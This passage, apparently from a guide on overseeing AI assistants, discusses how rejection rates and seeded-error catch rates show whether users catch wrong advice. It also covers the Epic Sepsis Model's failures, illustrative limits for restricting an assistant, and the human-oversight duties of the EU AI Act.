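The rejection rate is hard to interpret alone. Sánchez points out that a rate near zero may mean that users accept everything, or that the assistant is accurate and the cases are easy. A high rate may mean that users are watchful or that they are tired of alerts. Combining the rejection rate with the catch rate on seeded errors helps distinguish these explanations.

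Rejections also don't reveal the errors that users missed. In the nurse's example, six of the 888 accepted recommendations were wrong, so an expert who reviewed 300 of them at random would find about two. The expert should also review advice that fits a known failure pattern or could have done serious harm. People who distrust AI may be good at this work, since in Beck and colleagues' experiment they detected more errors and were more accurate overall.

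### When to restrict the assistant's use

Individual users may be unable to notice that a system performs badly. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An independent study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not see this pattern because they saw one patient at a time.

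An organisation also does better to agree on limits in advance, based on events more common than harm, because it can't wait for harm to show up in its statistics. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious adverse events, and reviewers linked none of them to the assistant, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The limits below are illustrative.

| What the records show | Response |
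|---|---|
| Wrong advice led to serious harm, or nearly did | Stop using the assistant for that type of question until an expert has reviewed it |
| An expert finds ten or more errors in 200 random answers, when the usual rate is 2% | Return to the previous version, or require a check on every serious answer |
| Users catch too few seeded errors of a dangerous kind | Require an independent check or a call for those cases |
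| Users decide better without the assistant on some type of case | Withdraw it for that type |
| Users do worse offline than before its introduction | Schedule regular work without it, and don't send them out of range alone until they recover |

Ten errors in 200 answers would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the true rate were still 2%. The organisation should also track the share of all advice that is wrong and gets past the user, which is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors the user misses. For the watchful nurse, this share is 2% × 30% = 0.6%. If an update raised the error rate to 5% and the nurse still caught 70% of errors, the share would rise to 1.5%.

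### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the text adopted in 2024 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

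An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Sánchez, who checked the official text in September, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products under other safety laws, including most medical devices that use AI. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

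Article 4 of the 2024 text is broader. Since February 2025, it has required providers and users of any AI system to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. In its proposal for the amendment, the European Commission wanted to replace this requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such knowledge. An organisation should check the current consolidated text before relying on either version.

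Many field assistants will fall outside the EU AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems. Annex III does not list general farm advice or machine repair, although it does cover safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The Act sets no minimum catch rate for the systems it does cover. Sánchez warns that an organisation could satisfy a human oversight requirement by having someone countersign recommendations without examining them. Overseers' results on seeded errors would be much better evidence of their competence than a course certificate.
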